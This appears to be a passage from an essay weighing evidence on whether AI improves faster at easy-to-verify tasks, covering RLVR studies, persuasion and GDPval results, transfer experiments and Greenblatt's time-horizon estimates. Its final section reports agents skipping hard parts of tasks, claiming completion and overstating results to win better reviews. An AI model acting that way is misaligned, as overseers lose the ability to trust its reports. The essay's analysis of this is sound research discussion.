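Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, get larger gains by helping the model with problems it always fails. They sample up to 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, then train the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them. RLVR then continues on a mix that includes enough problems the model can sometimes solve. They run this cycle three times.

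Across five models, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points below. Counting each model separately, the base models had failed 538 problems within 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of those but failed 38 that the base models had solved. Because training on the teacher's solutions is a form of distillation, the verifier can't account for all of the gain. But each round used only 20 examples, which suggests that a few demonstrations can make many more problems usable for RLVR.

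RLVR may also help a model solve new problems by making its existing skills more reliable. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 16.8%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, used four artificial algebraic systems, including one based on a Rubik's Cube, to test whether RLVR adds ability. They trained models only on single operations, then tested them on problems that combined two to five operations. Of the combined problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single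 operations they had previously mastered.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. At 0.24% per attempt, it has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, so it can solve some problems that looked impossible if it gets enough attempts. With ten steps instead of five, the same improvement takes the model from about 1 success in 170,000 attempts to 1 in 35. Few people would sample a base model enough times to see even one success, so on ten-step problems a gain in reliability is as useful as a new skill. This is the best reply to the elicitation argument, because even if RLVR only sharpens existing skills, it can still extend what a model can do. It also partly answers Keles, since trainers can create verifiable progress wherever they can reward the steps separately.

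### The Jacobian conjecture

In 2026 AI also solved open mathematical problems, whose answers could not have been in any model's training data. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which Terence Tao explains on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that a single polynomial map would then reverse it everywhere.

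Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to work on the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. On July 20 he announced a map in three dimensions that disproves the conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Such a map is easy to check, because one only has to compute its Jacobian determinant and find two points that it sends to the same place. Tao remarks that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find this map.

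The counterexample is strong evidence that AI can find new results, and it fits Wei's forecast well. But Fable's abilities come from pre-training as well as everything that followed, and people chose the question. Without a test that gives the base model the same prompts, tools and number of attempts, nobody can tell how much RLVR contributed.

The result weakens the lesson people might draw from Keles's example, though it doesn't make factoring any easier. A map whose determinant is almost constant is not a counterexample, so a right-or-wrong check gives a searcher little guidance, but Fable still helped to find a counterexample. A problem that offers no partial credit may be poor for training, but a model can still solve it with knowledge it gained elsewhere. Keles allows for this possibility for factoring, saying only that it has no patterns to exploit "to the best of our knowledge".

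### What each answer would mean for the law

If RLVR only draws out abilities the base model already has, a verifier would help less than Wei's forecast suggests. It could make a model reliable on problems the base model sometimes solves, but the rest would require better pre-training or a teacher. Anyone using the law to predict progress would need to measure the base model's pass@k as well as the quality of the verifier.

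Even if RLVR only draws out existing ability, verifiable tasks would be no harder to train, so the law's first claim would still hold. In the example with problems A and B, training raised average accuracy from 2% to 45%, and it needed a verifier to pick out the rare correct attempts. There is also plenty of ability left to draw out. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, the trained models' pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

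If RLVR can add ability, the forecast becomes more plausible, but a verifier alone still isn't enough. Cai and colleagues also needed a teacher's solutions, and Wang and colleagues needed problems that break down into steps a model can practise separately. A developer whose task has neither would have to hope that the base model sometimes solves it.

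## Whether hard-to-verify skills improve anyway

People draw two conclusions from the verifier's law. One is that AI improves only at verifiable tasks. Wei doesn't say this, and progress on any hard-to-verify task would refute it. The other is that AI improves *faster* at verifiable tasks, which is what Wei's jagged edge requires. Karpathy takes this view, saying that verifiable tasks progress rapidly while creative and strategic ones "lag by comparison". Examples of progress on hard-to-verify tasks can't settle the second claim, because it depends on how the rates of improvement compare.

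### Why the rates are hard to compare

If Wei is right that popular benchmarks tend to be easy to verify, few hard-to-verify tasks will have a long record of scores. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that all existing evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks. This includes HCAST, one of the task sets METR uses to estimate the length of tasks AI can complete. Rising benchmark scores therefore show that AI is improving quickly at verifiable tasks, but they don't show that it is improving more slowly at hard-to-verify ones.

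"Hard to verify" also covers very different tasks. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear, or if the goal is clear but it is hard to check whether it has been met. Checking can be expensive, as when the only real test of a new training method is a full-scale training run, or slow, as with a forecast about 2040. People may also disagree about the result, as they do about the quality of essays, no matter how long they have to read them.

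Each of these tasks lacks a different one of Wei's properties. A developer can pay for more checks on a task that is expensive to verify, and can train a model to forecast using questions whose outcomes are already known. But more money or time won't give a contested task an objectively correct answer. If Wei is right, AI should improve at tasks that are expensive to verify well before contested ones, and evidence about one kind may not apply to the other.

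### Persuasion and professional work

AI systems have become more persuasive even though persuasion has no answer key. Early systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

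The AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the policies themselves and spent about eight hours on paid research. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

Persuasion is slow to verify, but the result isn't disputed, because anyone can record a change in a rating or a donation. Each check needs a new person and a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes, and one person's response is noisy. The researchers prompted general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information, but didn't train them to persuade.

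When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed of writing, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. So its advantage seems to come largely from producing a lot of information quickly, which a model could learn from pre-training and other tasks. The study refutes the claim that only verifiable tasks improve, but it is weaker evidence about skills that depend on judgement.

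OpenAI's benchmark GDPval tests models on a broader range of professional work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An expert in the field compares a model's work with a human professional's, both unlabelled. *GDPval* (2025) reported that experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In updated results, the best model reached roughly 74%.

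Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks newer models on the same kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Wonder Full are within 10 points. The scores only compare models with one another, so they don't measure how often the models now beat professionals.

GDPval tasks are probably easier to verify than most professional work. Each ends in a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation, and has a rubric, so developers could train on similar tasks using rubric scores as rewards. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used three small LLM judges to compare the models' work with the experts', and pairs of judges agreed 72–77% of the time. Their judgments are noisy but may be good enough to train on. The scores don't show whether developers trained this way, so verifiers may have produced some of the gains.

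The experts' verdicts also have a weakness. *GDPval* acknowledges that the experts may have recognised some models by their style, and Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting.

### What carries over from maths and code

Commercial models usually go through pre-training, RLVR and training on human preferences, so you can't tell from their scores which stage improved a hard-to-verify skill. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated some of these causes by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. The reward came from an answer key for some copies and, for others, from a reward model, which is an AI model trained on human preferences to score whole answers.

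| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, answer key | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The conversation scores are win rates awarded by an LLM judge. On AlpacaEval 2, training on maths with an answer key produced about 45% as much gain as chat training did, and on Arena-Hard about 71%. Training on verifiable problems considerably improved open-ended answers, though some of the gain may have come from drawing out abilities the base model already had, since it had hardly any practice at conversation.

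More verifiable data didn't improve conversation as much as human preference data did. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size, was trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, drawn from many subjects, but scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation benchmarks. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but still rated the chat-trained model well ahead.

The maths results fit Wei's law less well. Chat training raised the MATH500 score almost as much as maths training did, although the reward model never saw a reference answer. The gap was clearer on the hardest problems, from the AIME competition, where training with the answer key scored 14.3% against 11.7% for chat training. If an exact check matters as much as the law suggests, the gap should have been larger. But Qwen models have also improved on maths with random rewards, so almost any training may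 draw out these skills.

Training on maths can also make a model worse at other things. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other declined.

To explain this, they treat reasoning as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. In an idealised version of their theory, training keeps the strategies that get the most support from similar training problems and drops the rest. Among those it keeps, the model's original preferences stay in proportion. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task is then:

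chance after training = base chance of favoured strategies that work ÷ base chance of all favoured strategies

Suppose that on a new task the base model sets up equations 50% of the time, works through cases 30% of the time and relies on remembered facts 20% of the time. If maths training stops the model relying on remembered facts and increases its use of the other two strategies by the same proportion, it will use equations 62.5% of the time and cases 37.5% of the time. The model will then be more likely to choose the right strategy on a task that only casework can solve, but will never choose it on a task that needs remembered facts. A real model wouldn't abandon a strategy so completely, but the example shows how the same training can help with one task and harm another.

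*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) concludes that a general preference for structured reasoning transfers to maths, but that carrying out the steps still requires training in maths itself. The paper tested two models on maths after training them on artificial tasks. One had learned to choose better approaches and did better on harder benchmarks, while the other was more reliable at long mechanical work such as polynomial division.

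Transfer can be large when the tasks are similar. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a model's pass@32 on a hard maths benchmark rose from 16% to 36% after post-training only on puzzles. That post-training included worked examples as well as reinforcement learning.

The model also needs some ability to begin with. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on one type of question about cause and effect and tested them on other types. RLVR carried over better than training directly on the answers, but only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. But puzzles, maths and these causal questions all have exact answers, so the results give little evidence about transfer to contested tasks.

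### Greenblatt's estimate of the gap

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes the most direct case that the gap between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify skills is real. He compares different kinds of work by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time.

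Greenblatt estimates that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas is about 20 times its horizon on METR's task suite. He had expected a factor of about 4, and now considers one well above 100 plausible. On two large software projects, his AI agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work.

The factor of 20 can be converted into a delay. According to Greenblatt, the horizon on METR's suite doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. A factor of 20 is about 4.3 doublings, so at that pace the horizon on METR's suite would reach the current horizon on easily verified tasks in about 15 months. By then, the horizon on those tasks would have grown further. He thinks it is growing faster than exponentially, because an AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely.

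His figures for ordinary work are less favourable to the law. He estimates that AI's time horizon on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies is a third to a half of its horizon on METR's suite, and says this gap doesn't seem to be growing rapidly. If the ratio stays constant, AI is improving at the same proportional rate on both.

These estimates rely heavily on Greenblatt's own trials, most of which he doesn't describe in detail. They also depend greatly on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI notes that a similar analysis based on chess would have given AI systems in the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. METR's suite is mostly software, so the factor of 20 compares two sets of software tasks and doesn't measure how far AI lags on essays or strategy.

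The tasks also differ in ways other than ease of checking. Greenblatt also gave his agents an AI research task that was easy to verify. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. This was only one task, and it involved improving something already well optimised. But verifiability can't explain why the agents did so much better on the software projects, which were also easy to verify.

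Greenblatt also thinks that AI has poor judgement in cases that aren't straightforward, which he calls taste, and that taste is improving much more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks. One explanation he offers is that taste comes mostly from pre-training, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and transfers poorly between fields. He guesses that pre-training progress is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. His view is the clearest support for the claim that verifiable skills improve faster, but it is one researcher's judgement and isn't based on a measurement of taste.

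### Checking during the work

Wei's law is about training, but a verifier also helps a model while it works. An AI agent can write tests for a program, run them, fix what fails and repeat, so a bad early decision seldom ruins the project. Greenblatt admits he had underestimated this. He distinguishes tasks that an AI can check itself, tasks that only its developer can check during training or evaluation, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. A maths problem with a hidden answer key could belong to the second group.

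He thinks AIs do much worse on tasks that only their developer can check than on tasks they can check themselves, and that the further drop to hard-to-check tasks is much smaller. If he is right, Wei's law explains only the smaller drop. A developer can train an AI on tasks in either of the first two groups, so the difference between them must come largely from the AI checking its work as it goes. AlphaEvolve improved its programs in much the same way.

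A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggests that the long horizons on these tasks reflect how easily people can divide the work, more than any training against a verifier. The commenter proposes measuring a task by how long each person would need to work on it if an unlimited supply of people could take turns. Someone rebuilding an existing program could pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, write the missing part and run the tests again. A project that would take one programmer a year might then need only a few days from each person.

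Greenblatt broadly agrees, and thinks the horizon on this measure could well be only a few days. But he had in mind a budget of about 1% to 100% of what human workers would cost, rather than unlimited labour. A one-week horizon on this measure could also have large practical effects, since many AI agents can work on the pieces. He adds that AI may soon be especially good at working this way, because it can leave notes for other agents and quickly pick up a project from written records.

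The two explanations overlap, because tests help make the work easy to divide. Without them, a newcomer who understood only one part of a program couldn't tell whether a change had broken something else. Still, the objection weakens long horizons as evidence for Wei's law. If the objection is right, results should be less impressive on tasks that are easy to check but hard to split, whereas the law gives no reason to expect a difference.

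### Poor attempts and polished ones

Progress on hard-to-verify tasks may also be easy to miss. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper. In the experiment, two players debate which digit an image shows by revealing a few pixels at a time to a judge. The test's author scored each attempt against 14 requirements.

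Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5 when judged only on whether the whole reproduction was correct, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the debaters partners instead of opponents.

The author argues that the task would have looked unverifiable in 2023 because the attempts were too poor for any check to separate better from worse. Once models produced partial solutions, the same list could rank them. A task can therefore gain Wei's fifth property, continuous reward, because models improve, even if the verifier doesn't change. This is a good objection to treating verifiability as a fixed feature of a task. But the experiment had a published description and a correct version to aim for, so the test doesn't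 show that contested tasks will also become verifiable.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt says he thinks AI is getting better at making its work seem good faster than at making it good, especially where checking is hard. In his experience, agents often skipped difficult parts of a task and then reported that they had finished. Asking another AI to review the work only partly helped, because runs in which the agent cheated and overstated its results sometimes achieved less but got better reviews. He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded this behaviour.

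His evidence is mostly personal experience on unusually long and difficult projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on work like his. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and where checking the work may be little easier than doing it.

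If he is right, some of the apparent progress on hard-to-verify tasks is progress at impressing judges. This is most likely to distort scores from LLM judges, but it can also distort expert comparisons when the expert sees only the finished product. The persuasion results are less vulnerable because the task was to change people's minds, but they also suggest that models are getting better at winning over their evaluators. It is harder to get a high score by impressing a judge who checks the work against a list like the 14 requirements than one who gives an overall impression. However, the person writing the list must already know what a correct result contains, and for a new research idea nobody may know that yet.
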